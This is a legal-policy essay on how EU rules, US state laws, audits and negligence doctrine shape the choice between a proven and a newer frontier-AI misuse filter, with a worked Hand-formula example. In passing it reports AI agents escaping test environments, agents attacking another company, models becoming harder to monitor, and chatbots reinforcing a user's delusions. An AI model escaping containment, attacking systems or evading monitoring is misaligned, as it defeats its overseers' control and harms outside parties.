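The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and for a company with a turnover of €50 billion the limit would be €1.5 billion. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, which could cost a developer more than the fine.

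The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

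By mid-September, after agents had escaped from their test environments, a Commission spokesman was saying that it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, etailment reported. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

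The open letter called on the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary, which suggests that the Commission had not yet publicly taken those steps. The questions already put some pressure on companies, because a company can be fined for answering a request with incorrect or misleading information.

The European Union rules give developers less help in choosing a safeguard. In May 2026 The Future Society was still asking the AI Office for guidance on how to judge whether a measure is state of the art, including how to evaluate its effectiveness. The subjects of the information requests indicate officials' concerns, but a company cannot determine from a question about monitoring whether to keep one safeguard or install another.

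## United States law for frontier AI

American law requires frontier developers to justify much less in advance than the EU's Code of Practice does. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, but California, New York and Illinois require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. None of them requires a particular filter. If a safeguard failed and somebody was injured, a court would still have to decide under negligence or product liability law whether the company should have used a better one.

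### State laws on safety frameworks

California first tried to set a standard of care directly with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It listed several considerations for judging that care, including how a company's safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Common practice would therefore have been relevant evidence but not a complete defence.

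Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, which could give the public a false sense of security. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reports that the bill also drew criticism for "heavy-handed mandates".

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies on disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as the sponsor's attempt to step back from direct mandates and pursue similar goals through transparency. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish and comply with a "frontier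 AI framework", its written protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 does not define a best practice or specify who decides when the industry has reached consensus. Read literally, it requires the company to explain how it deals with best practices, but not to adopt every one. The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" resembles the EU Code's definition of best practice, and both are less demanding than the German accepted rules of technology. A company could therefore keep Safeguard A, and Safeguard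 B could not be a consensus best practice while only its inventor used it.

The duty to comply with the framework probably matters more than that phrase. If a company promises to have outside experts test every new filter and then skips a test, it breaks the law even if nobody is injured, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. But since the company writes the promises, it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. An outside test could show that a company broke a promise to keep its failure rate below 1 per cent, but it would be much harder to show that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate mitigations". SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which discourages exaggeration but does not require companies to promise more.

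California has no procedure for raising the level of safety as the technology improves. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the act applies to, but this review does not cover the companies' safeguards. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar criticism. The group wants federal agencies to have the power to set formal standards, including minimum safety measures.

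New York started with a stricter rule and then moved closer to California's. The RAISE Act passed by the legislature in 2025 required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The replacement, signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

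New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects, and to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

The findings in both acts mention developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This resembles the Kalkar rule that the accepted probability of an accident must fall as the possible harm grows. But findings explain why a legislature acted and create no duty by themselves, so neither state can fine a company merely for taking too little care.

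New York's act gives nobody a private right to sue over a violation, but it preserves all duties and remedies under other law. An injured person could therefore bring an ordinary negligence claim and cite the findings and the developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence. Whether a court would also treat the violation as negligence per se is untested.

### Compliance audits

Illinois enacted a third law, SB 315, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first in the country to mandate outside audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance", according to DLA Piper (2026). The version that passed the first chamber (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*) uses California's wording about industry-consensus best practices.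 According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the final act encourages but does not require companies to publish information that matches or exceeds industry best practices.

An audit of this kind should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but it is less useful for judging whether the framework is good enough. If a company promised to run Safeguard A on every request and did so, an auditor could report full compliance even though attackers had learned to defeat it. A future federal standard might do more. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that state officials must designate federal rules on catastrophic risk, incident reporting and audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and that companies can then comply with those instead.

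California passed a law on AI auditors, AB 1405, in September 2026. From January 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI rules must register with the state. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not audit their own work, or assign an audit to anyone who, in the previous 12 months, played a material role in the audited subject at the company. The law does not require developers to hire an auditor.

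The audit report could be used as evidence in later lawsuits. For each deficiency, the auditor must describe measures that would reasonably fix it, where appropriate, and must keep the report for at least ten years. Suppose an auditor reported in March that Safeguard A missed a certain kind of attack and that Safeguard B would reasonably address it. If the company did nothing and a user got past A that way in June, anyone injured as a result would have written evidence of both the weakness and a remedy. A company may therefore prefer not to have an audit if it has the choice.

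### Certification in exchange for protection

A company would have a stronger reason to invite an outside assessment if passing it reduced the threat of lawsuits. Ball (2025), then a fellow at Fathom, proposed such a safe harbour in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise private bodies to check developers that volunteered. If a body confirmed that a developer met "a heightened standard of care", the developer would be protected from tort liability for users' misuse of its systems. Other liability, such as under civil rights and consumer protection law, would remain.

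Several private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball prefers this to a single regulator because he doubts that government can adapt its standards quickly enough. He also wants the bodies to oversee whole companies instead of individual models, since developers adjust their models almost weekly. An intermediary could pass safety research between rival developers, who might breach antitrust law by sharing it directly.

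Under the proposal, a developer could also ask its certifier before release whether Safeguard A was enough, instead of waiting years for a jury to decide. But Ball leaves the content of the standard to the certifiers, so one might require Safeguard B while another accepted A. Competition between certifiers gives the plan its flexibility, but it is also the plan's main weakness, because developers would have reason to choose the least demanding certifier. Ball includes protections against a race to the bottom, but they depend on officials noticing when a certifier is too lenient, and a large part of the case for private certifiers is that government is short of the expertise needed to judge this.

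Victims of misuse would lose the most. If a criminal got past a certified filter and used the model to plan an attack, the people injured could sue the criminal, who might have no money, but not the developer. The victims never agreed to this exchange. The protection may also be less attractive to developers than it appears, because a developer that expects courts to shield it from liability for misuse anyway, as some courts have shielded gun manufacturers, has less reason to pay for certification.

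Fathom sponsored a California bill, SB 813, based on a similar exchange. As amended in March 2025, the bill would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model or application that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Later that spring, lawmakers replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. This benefit was smaller than it sounds, because a negligence claimant already has to prove carelessness. It also might not have helped against strict product liability claims, which do not depend on carelessness.

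The legislature also removed the presumption of care from SB 813 before Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit under a standard identified through the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury could consider a good audit of Safeguard A and still find that the company should have replaced the safeguard. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability. The state will designate qualified auditors, called independent verification organisations, but developers do not have to use them, and the state will not endorse any model.

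A June 2026 draft would have gone further in setting standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a state commission would have published a minimum standard for compliance with existing law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded that minimum. The advanced standard would have required both "emerging best practices" and "demonstrable outcomes". Safeguard B might have counted as an emerging practice but would also have needed evidence that it worked. AI safety groups supported the draft, and technology trade associations opposed it.

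The final act drops both standards. By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing auditors, after consulting working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Voluntary audits may still become common if insurers or large customers ask for them, but the legislature has removed the main incentive in Ball's proposal.

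Some developers now support a much stronger role for outside testers. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that officials should be able to block the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards. None of the state laws gives officials that power.

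### Company frameworks as evidence of custom

The frameworks that companies publish under these laws may help a court establish what careful developers usually do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe tests for them. They also commit the company to stronger security for model weights and stronger controls on use once a model reaches a threshold. Many describe conditions under which the company would stop a release or pause development.

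A large developer that released a model without testing for dangerous capabilities would have trouble explaining why it skipped tests that its main competitors all promise. SB 53 also helps the claimant, because its findings describe publishing safety frameworks as an industry best practice. A framework is less helpful for choosing between Safeguard A and Safeguard B, since companies usually describe a filter's purpose without committing to a particular design.

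A company may also fail to take a precaution it has promised. The new laws make this less likely, because a company that ignores its framework now risks a penalty. Its framework is therefore better evidence of its practice than a voluntary document was. American courts generally let a jury see a company's internal rules but do not treat them as the standard of care. If they did, a company that promised more than its competitors would face liability for falling short of a standthat the law did not impose on anyone else.

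Developers made further promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A claimant could still use it to help show that leading developers regard outside audits as feasible, but it does not settle which safeguards an auditor should expect.

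### Clauses about rivals

Some frameworks let a company reduce its precautions in response to what its competitors do. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked another company, so this clause may change.

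Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar clause on lowering safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Google DeepMind's framework is less specific, but the company wrote in 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

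The argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, a careful developer that uses a strict filter loses customers without making the public much safer. This argument is fairly persuasive for harms that any of several models could enable, but much weaker for harms that depend on the particular product, such as a chatbot encouraging a lonely teenager to trust it.

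The clauses could also lower a standard of care based on custom. Suppose five developers all keep the failure rate of their weapons filters below 1 per cent on a shared test. One then releases a model with a failure rate of 5 per cent. Two others invoke their clauses and relax their filters to 4 per cent, which is still more protective than the rival's. Three of the five companies' filters now fail at least 4 per cent of the time, and a court that looks at what most of the industry does would find a standard at least four times as lax as before. If another company's failure rate later rises to 8 per cent, the others can relax their filters again.

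State law would make this process public but would not stop it. A company that relaxes a filter, as a clause in its framework allows, is still following the framework. If it rewrites the framework instead, California and New York require it to publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons.

A court does not have to accept the lower standard, since an industry's custom is only evidence of reasonable care, as The T.J. Hooper established. A developer that ran a stricter filter last year could hardly argue that the filter was impractical. It would have to argue that the filter was no longer worth running because attackers could go elsewhere, and a jury might not accept that from a company that had helped make that possible. The developer might do better on causation, by arguing that this attacker would have obtained the same help from a competitor.

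### Lawsuits over chatbots

The cases already in court mostly concern chatbot conversations with vulnerable people. Ramakrishnan lists Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI among the first major batch of tort suits about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

In Garcia, the mother of a 14-year-old boy argued that the company could have checked users' ages, given them a way to report problems and let them exclude indecent content. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let her negligence and product liability claims proceed. It treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to a filter, because a filter is meant to change the model's output. The parties agreed to settle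 in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the missing features made the app defective or the company careless.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that its moderation software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but that ChatGPT had never ended a conversation. The precautions they wanted included age checks, parental controls, refusals that a user could not talk the model out of, and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

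OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the parents sued. California bars claimants from using such later improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in Ault v. International Harvester (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. If a California court treats ChatGPT as a product, the jury may hear about the new controls as evidence that the earlier design was defective. In a pure negligence case, the parents could use the controls only for other purposes, such as proving feasibility if OpenAI disputed it.

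More suits followed, including Shamblin v. OpenAI and six others in November 2025. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her and himself. This case is closer to the suits that would follow a catastrophe, because Adams was not the person using the model.

No court has set a standard of care for frontier AI safeguards. Public reports through late 2026 show no ruling or verdict on breach in any of these cases, and only preliminary decisions on whether a chatbot is a product. Even a verdict against OpenAI in Raine might offer little guidance on a choice like the one between Safeguard A and Safeguard B. The parents mostly argue that OpenAI should have used familiar measures, such as parental controls, and acted on warnings from software it already ran. Their case is therefore closer to that of the tugs with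 broken radios than to a dispute over a three-month-old filter.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Claimants can often plead several kinds of claim, so courts will also influence which branch of law is applied most. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* in 2026, defends negligence as the main one. He acknowledges that most earlier scholarship on AI liability was hostile to it, but much of that work dealt with narrower systems such as self-driving cars. Foundation models can serve as speakers, tools and agents in many fields. He argues that negligence suits them because it is the most general and flexible claim in American tort law.

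Ramakrishnan points to gaps in product liability for the theft of stored weights, open-source release and a company's internal use of its own models. For example, if an agent escapes from an internal test and damages another company's computers, the developer may not have sold anything. The injured company would have difficulty suing over a defective product, but it could still argue that the developer was careless in isolating the agent.

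His main argument against strict liability is that it can deter a developer from releasing a model whose benefits exceed its harm, because the developer does not receive all the benefits. For example, a model might earn its developer $100 million and bring other people benefits worth $400 million, but cause $200 million of harm that no reasonable safeguard could prevent. The benefits would exceed the harm by $300 million. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm and lose $100 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would not pay for the harm, so it could release the model.

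The main objection to negligence is that victims bear the losses, $200 million in this example, so that other people can benefit. Scholars such as Gabriel Weil, whose work Ramakrishnan cites, defend strict liability for advanced AI. A legislature could make developers pay for the harm and subsidise useful models from taxes, though it would have to estimate the benefits correctly. Under negligence, a company avoids liability only if its safeguards were reasonable. If courts set the standard for reasonable safeguards too low, developers will cause harm that they could have prevented cheaply.

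A second objection comes from the economic theory of tort law. Steven Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence liability gives people a reason to take more care but little reason to engage less often in a dangerous activity. A jury is less likely to ask whether a company should have offered a model to a hundred million people, or released it at all, than whether it should have used a better filter. If even the best filter misses too many attacks, a jury that considers only filters may overlook the most effective precaution, which is to limit or withhold the model's release.

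Claimants also have to prove breach, and they know much less than the developer about how its safeguards work. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine is meant to help them. It would let a claimant reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model behaved much as a human wrongdoer would, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. It would help, for example, if an agent stole money on its own. If a skilled attacker spent days defeating a filter, the failure might not count as a malfunction, because nobody can legitimately expect a filter to stop every attack.

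In such a case, the claimant would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done instead. Negligence law lets a jury consider Safeguard B but gives the jury no rule for weighing B's better test results against A's longer record.

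## Comparing a stronger new safeguard with a weaker proven one

The closest thing to such a rule in American law is a formula Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947, fifteen years after his opinion in The T.J. Hooper. A court could add one term to the formula and use it to compare Safeguard B with Safeguard A.

### The Carroll Towing formula

In January 1944 the barge Anna C, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges outside it. Two men from the tug Carroll checked its ropes, then cast off a line so that the tug could fetch another barge. All six barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in the Anna C. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon.

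In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the court had to decide whether a barge's owner should bear part of the loss. Hand (1947) reviewed a century of cases about unattended vessels and found no general rule. He explained that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions. The owner is liable when the burden is less than P × L.

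Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being absent. He left open whether custom should determine if an attendant was required at night.

P × L is the expected loss without the precaution. A precaution saves that whole amount only if it always works, so the formula needs another term, the probability that the precaution works. A precaution is then required if its burden is less than P × L multiplied by that probability. Hand did not need the extra term because he had already decided, on the facts, what an attendant would have prevented. He thought an attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, since the tug's men would have ignored any protest, but would have called for help in time to prevent the sinking. The owner therefore recovered all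 of its damages for the collision but only two thirds for the sinking.

### Replacing A, adding B or testing B

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a model without safeguards has a 1 per cent chance each year of enabling an attack that causes $10 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. Safeguard A stops 80 per cent of such attacks, which reduces the expected loss to $20 million. Safeguard B stops 98 per cent if its inventor's test results hold for this company's model and for real attackers, which reduces the expected loss to $2 million. If the results do not hold, B stops 50 per cent, and the expected loss is $50 million. The probability that the results hold is q.

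If the company replaces A with B, the expected loss in millions of dollars is 2q + 50(1 − q), or 50 − 48q. That is less than A's $20 million only if q is greater than 30/48, or 0.625. If B's results had an even chance of holding, switching would raise the expected loss from $20 million to $26 million, even if B cost nothing.

Adding B to A is much safer. If B works, the loss falls from $20 million to $2 million, and if B fails, A still stops 80 per cent. The expected gain is $18 million × q, where q is the probability that B works. If running both filters costs $4 million a year, due care requires adding B once q exceeds 4/18, or about 0.22.

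This calculation assumes that if B fails, it stops no attacks that A misses. If the two filters missed attacks independently, even a B that stopped only half of all attacks would save $10 million by halving the remaining loss, so it would be worth $4 million at any value of q. But the company cannot count on this, since the same attacks may defeat both filters.

The company could also test B before deciding. A perfect test would always reveal whether B's results hold, so the company could switch to B if they did and keep A if they did not. At q = 0.5, the four choices compare as follows:

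| Choice | Loss if B's results hold | Loss if they do not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Replace A with B | $2 million | $50 million | $26 million |
| Add B to A | $2 million | $20 million | $11 million, plus $4 million to run both |
| Test B, then replace A only if B passes | $2 million | $20 million | $11 million, plus the cost of the test |

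The test reduces the expected loss from $20 million to $11 million, so it is worth up to $9 million. Testing is worthwhile even for a company that is fairly sure of B. At q = 0.9, the expected loss is $6.8 million if the company replaces A immediately and $3.8 million if it tests first, so the test is worth up to $3 million.

Real tests are imperfect. If a test always passes a good filter but also passes a bad one a fifth of the time, it would be worth $6 million instead of $9 million at q = 0.5. Finding test attacks that resemble the ones real attackers will use is harder than running enough trials. Thirty trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 10 per cent (by the 3/n rule), which is far from the 50 per cent of a failed B.

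A test is also worth less when it leaves little time to use the results. If testing takes three months and the company retires the model after six, the company benefits from the results for only a quarter of a year, and the perfect test is worth $2.25 million. The test is worth more if the results also apply to the next model.

So when q is between 0.22 and 0.625, a company may have a duty to add or test B, but no duty to replace A with it. A court could find a company negligent for neither adding nor testing B, and still reject a claim that it should have switched to B straight away.

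The claimant would also have to prove causation. If B's results hold, B would stop 90 per cent of the attacks that get past A. At q = 0.5, the chance that B would have stopped a given one of those attacks is only 45 per cent, which falls short of the balance of probabilities. Running B on the actual attack could settle the matter, but only if someone kept a record of it. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the proof of causation when carelessness is clear. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), the Second Circuit let a court infer causation when a careless act had increased the chance of a certain kind of accident and that kind then happened. A company that had carelessly left out B might lose on that reasoning.

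### Harmless work that B blocks

Stricter filters also impose costs on users. Suppose the harmless requests B wrongly blocks are worth $6 million a year more than those A blocks. Replacing A with B is then justified only if q exceeds 0.75, up from 0.625. Adding B to A costs $10 million in total, so q must exceed about 0.56. If the additional blocked requests are worth more than $14 million, due care does not require adding B even if its results are certain to hold, because the total cost exceeds the $18 million that B could save.

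A company can often reduce this burden by running B on fewer requests. Suppose B would block $15 million of useful work if it checked every request, but questions about pathogens account for 90 per cent of the expected loss and only 5 per cent of the blocked work. If the company runs B on those questions alone, the possible gain is $16.2 million and the blocked work is worth $750,000. Even if the running cost stays at $4 million, B is due once q exceeds about 0.29. That B blocks too much is therefore a good objection to running it on every request, but a weaker one to running it only where the danger is concentrated.

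The company and its users may value the blocked work differently. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks for code that could injure somebody but probably wants it for a harmless purpose. A developer that must pay for all misuse has a strong reason to refuse, because the user bears the loss of the code. A general subsidy for AI development would not change this, because the developer would receive the money either way. Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law also leads to some excessive blocking, since lawsuits are expensive and courts make mistakes.

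### Losses that money cannot repair

The formula gives equal weight to a dollar of harm to a victim and a dollar spent on a safeguard. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, argues that this sets the standard of care too low when people are risk-averse and insurance is expensive. He cites evidence that premiums often include a loading of 30 to 40 per cent to cover the insurer's costs and profit. If a court counted each dollar of expected loss as $1.35 to reflect this loading, the threshold for adding B would fall from 0.22 to about 0.16. If it counted each dollar three times, because no payment can compensate the dead, the threshold would fall to about 0.07.

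Giving more weight to victims' losses would leave the threshold for replacing A at 0.625, because victims are exposed under both choices and the expected harm under A and B would rise by the same proportion. The severity of a possible catastrophe is a good reason to spend more on precautions, but it doesn't justify replacing a working filter with one that might fail.

Some losses also exceed what the company could pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion of assets whose model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and halves the risk to 1 per cent. An advanced one costs $50 million and reduces it to 0.5 per cent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and reduces it to 0.1 per cent. The comprehensive programme is clearly worth having, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another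 $800 million of expected harm.

Under strict liability, though, the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion. Its safety spending and expected losses total $60 million with the basic programme, $75 million with the advanced one and $205 million with the comprehensive one, so a purely self-interested developer would choose the basic programme. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a significant incentive to choose the other two, because a careful developer may escape liability altogether. His figures support this for the advanced programme. If courts required that level of care, the developer would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million total for the basic programme. But the threat of ordinary damages alone could not make it worth spending $200 million on the comprehensive programme, because even with no safeguards the developer's expected loss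 is only 2 per cent of $5 billion, or $100 million.

He also warns that a developer that has caused a disaster may race ahead with risky projects before it loses the lawsuit. If it expects to go bankrupt anyway, it has little left to lose and may hope to earn enough to survive.

A company that does everything the Hand formula requires still leaves some risk with other people. If it runs both filters at q = 0.5, those people bear an expected loss of $11 million a year. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* would keep the formula for harm between parties who deal with each other voluntarily. For harm to outsiders, it proposes dividing the loss according to how much each side caused it, so that both have reason to reduce the risk. The victims of an engineered disease could have done almost nothing to prevent it, so they would presumably bear little of the loss under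 such a rule.

### How custom discourages new safeguards

The calculations so far concern what a company should do, but it may benefit from choosing differently, particularly if courts rely on custom. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and Innovation* that judging care by conventional methods taxes innovators and subsidises those who copy existing technology.

Parchomovsky and Stein imagine a doctor, Jane, who invents a new way to stabilise the heads of people hurt in car accidents. It permanently injures 20 in every 1,000 patients, whereas the customary method injures 50 and costs the same. Doctors who use the customary method may defeat every claim because they followed custom, while Jane may have to compensate every patient her method injures, so she would be better off keeping her invention to herself.

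Rules of evidence can further disadvantage a doctor who tries a new method. Under the Frye doctrine, which many state courts follow, judges exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, and testimony supporting a new method likely does. Juries may also infer carelessness from an unusual accident, and a doctor who took the conventional precautions can usually avoid that inference more easily than one who tried something new. Parchomovsky and Stein expect inventors to respond by making small improvements to accepted methods, or by patenting inventions and leaving them unused.

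The same problem would arise with safeguard B if courts treated A as a complete defence. If q is 0.9, replacing A with B would reduce the public's expected loss from $20 million to $6.8 million, but it would raise the company's expected liability from nothing to as much as $6.8 million. Adding B to A would avoid that liability because the company would still be using the customary filter. But it would cost the company another $4 million without reducing its liability, which would already be zero.

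The tax on B is probably smaller than in Jane's case, because American courts outside medicine treat custom only as evidence, so a company that kept A could still lose. Parchomovsky and Stein want courts to go further, either by comparing costs and benefits instead of giving custom special status, or by giving innovations the same status as custom. They acknowledge that custom makes verdicts more predictable, but argue that this benefit can never exceed the total value of tort suits, whereas the value of innovation is virtually limitless. But a failed innovation can also cause very large losses. If every developer replaced A with B and B failed, the expected loss for each model would rise from $20 million to $50 million. Giving B the status of custom before anyone had tested it would encourage developers to make that switch.

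There is also evidence that liability can encourage innovation. The Cato Institute's *Tort Reform Innovation* reports that patenting in medical instruments was roughly 14 per cent lower where the law capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. The proposed explanation is that the threat of large awards leads users to adopt safer devices, and that this demand encourages inventors more than the threat discourages them. However, patents are an imperfect measure of safety. Doctors also buy their instruments from other companies, whereas frontier developers mostly build their own filters and would have to license them to one another to create a similar market.

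*Torts v. Technology* (2016) also disputes the idea that American tort law is hostile to new technology. It argues that firms can avoid potentially ruinous liability for risks nobody could have known about. That would protect a company if B failed against an attack nobody could have foreseen, but it would give less protection if the company had replaced A with B knowing that no outsider had tested B.

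### When the law should demand the new technology

A court that applies the Hand formula to B needs to know what B would cost. The developer knows much more about this than the court and has reason to exaggerate. *Innovative negligence rules* (2014), an economic model by Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, starts from this problem. If courts cannot verify the cost of adoption, they cannot get parties to make the right adoption decisions simply by treating a failure to adopt as negligence. In the model, courts instead adjust the required level of care to the technology a party has chosen, raising or lowering it depending on whether the technology reduces or increases expected harm.

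*Innovative Negligence Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni 2013, an earlier version) recommends strict liability when the injurer could adopt a technology that reduces expected harm, and negligence when the victim could. The A and B figures illustrate why. At q = 0.5, adding B reduces the expected loss by $9 million. A developer that pays for all harm saves that $9 million itself, so it will add B if B really costs $4 million and leave it out if B costs $12 million, without a judge having to determine the cost. If the developer owes nothing as long as it uses A, it saves nothing by adding B and will leave it out at either cost.

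They would also base a negligence standard mainly on the safety achieved rather than the money spent. If the law required companies to stop 80 per cent of attacks, a company that invented a cheaper way to do so would keep the savings, but it would save nothing if the law instead required $10 million of safety spending.

Victims of AI misuse cannot install a developer's filters, so this argument favours strict liability for frontier developers. But strict liability works only if the developer can pay, and a developer could not pay for the largest catastrophes. Strict liability also conflicts with Ramakrishnan's reason for preferring negligence, which is that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models.

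Franzoni's other work supports negligence in some cases and strict liability in others. His analysis of scientific uncertainty favours negligence when harms are correlated and victims numerous, and a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy would cause that kind of harm. *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* considers an injurer and a victim who estimate the risk differently. Precautions follow the injurer's estimate under strict liability and the victim's under negligence. Franzoni finds negligence better when the injurer is more worried, and strict liability with extra damages better when the victim is. A developer may be more worried than the public if it has seen its own filter fail in tests, or less worried if it believes its own marketing claims.

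*Liability for Robots* proposes an intermediate rule that would make a manufacturer pay whenever neither the operator nor the victim was negligent. The rule is meant to encourage research into safer robots and the adoption of newer technology. It would suit accidents in which an AI agent goes wrong by itself. It would do little to encourage filters against deliberate misuse, because a user who planned an attack would bear the primary liability.

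### How liability can discourage safety research

A company that tests its safeguards thoroughly also creates evidence that claimants can use against it. Ramakrishnan explains that a record of known risks can help claimants prove what caused an injury. It can also show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead a jury to award punitive damages on top of compensation. A perfect test of B is worth $9 million at q = 0.5. But if the company thinks the results carry a 10 per cent chance of a $100 million punitive award, the test has an expected cost of $10 million, and the company may decide not to run it.

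Tobacco and chemical companies faced similar incentives, but regulators can require manufacturers to test dangerous products or report their hazards. Frontier developers in the United States have weaker duties to do either. Ramakrishnan does not assume that these developers act only from self-interest, but he sees no good reason to think they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

Strict liability would not solve the problem, because proof that a developer knew of a danger would still increase the damages. It could make the problem worse by giving developers more reason to avoid evidence of causation. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs may show that an attacker used the model, but if it publishes the weights, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. A developer can therefore reduce its liability by choosing the riskier form of release.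 Negligence law at least offsets this incentive, because a jury can find that choice careless.

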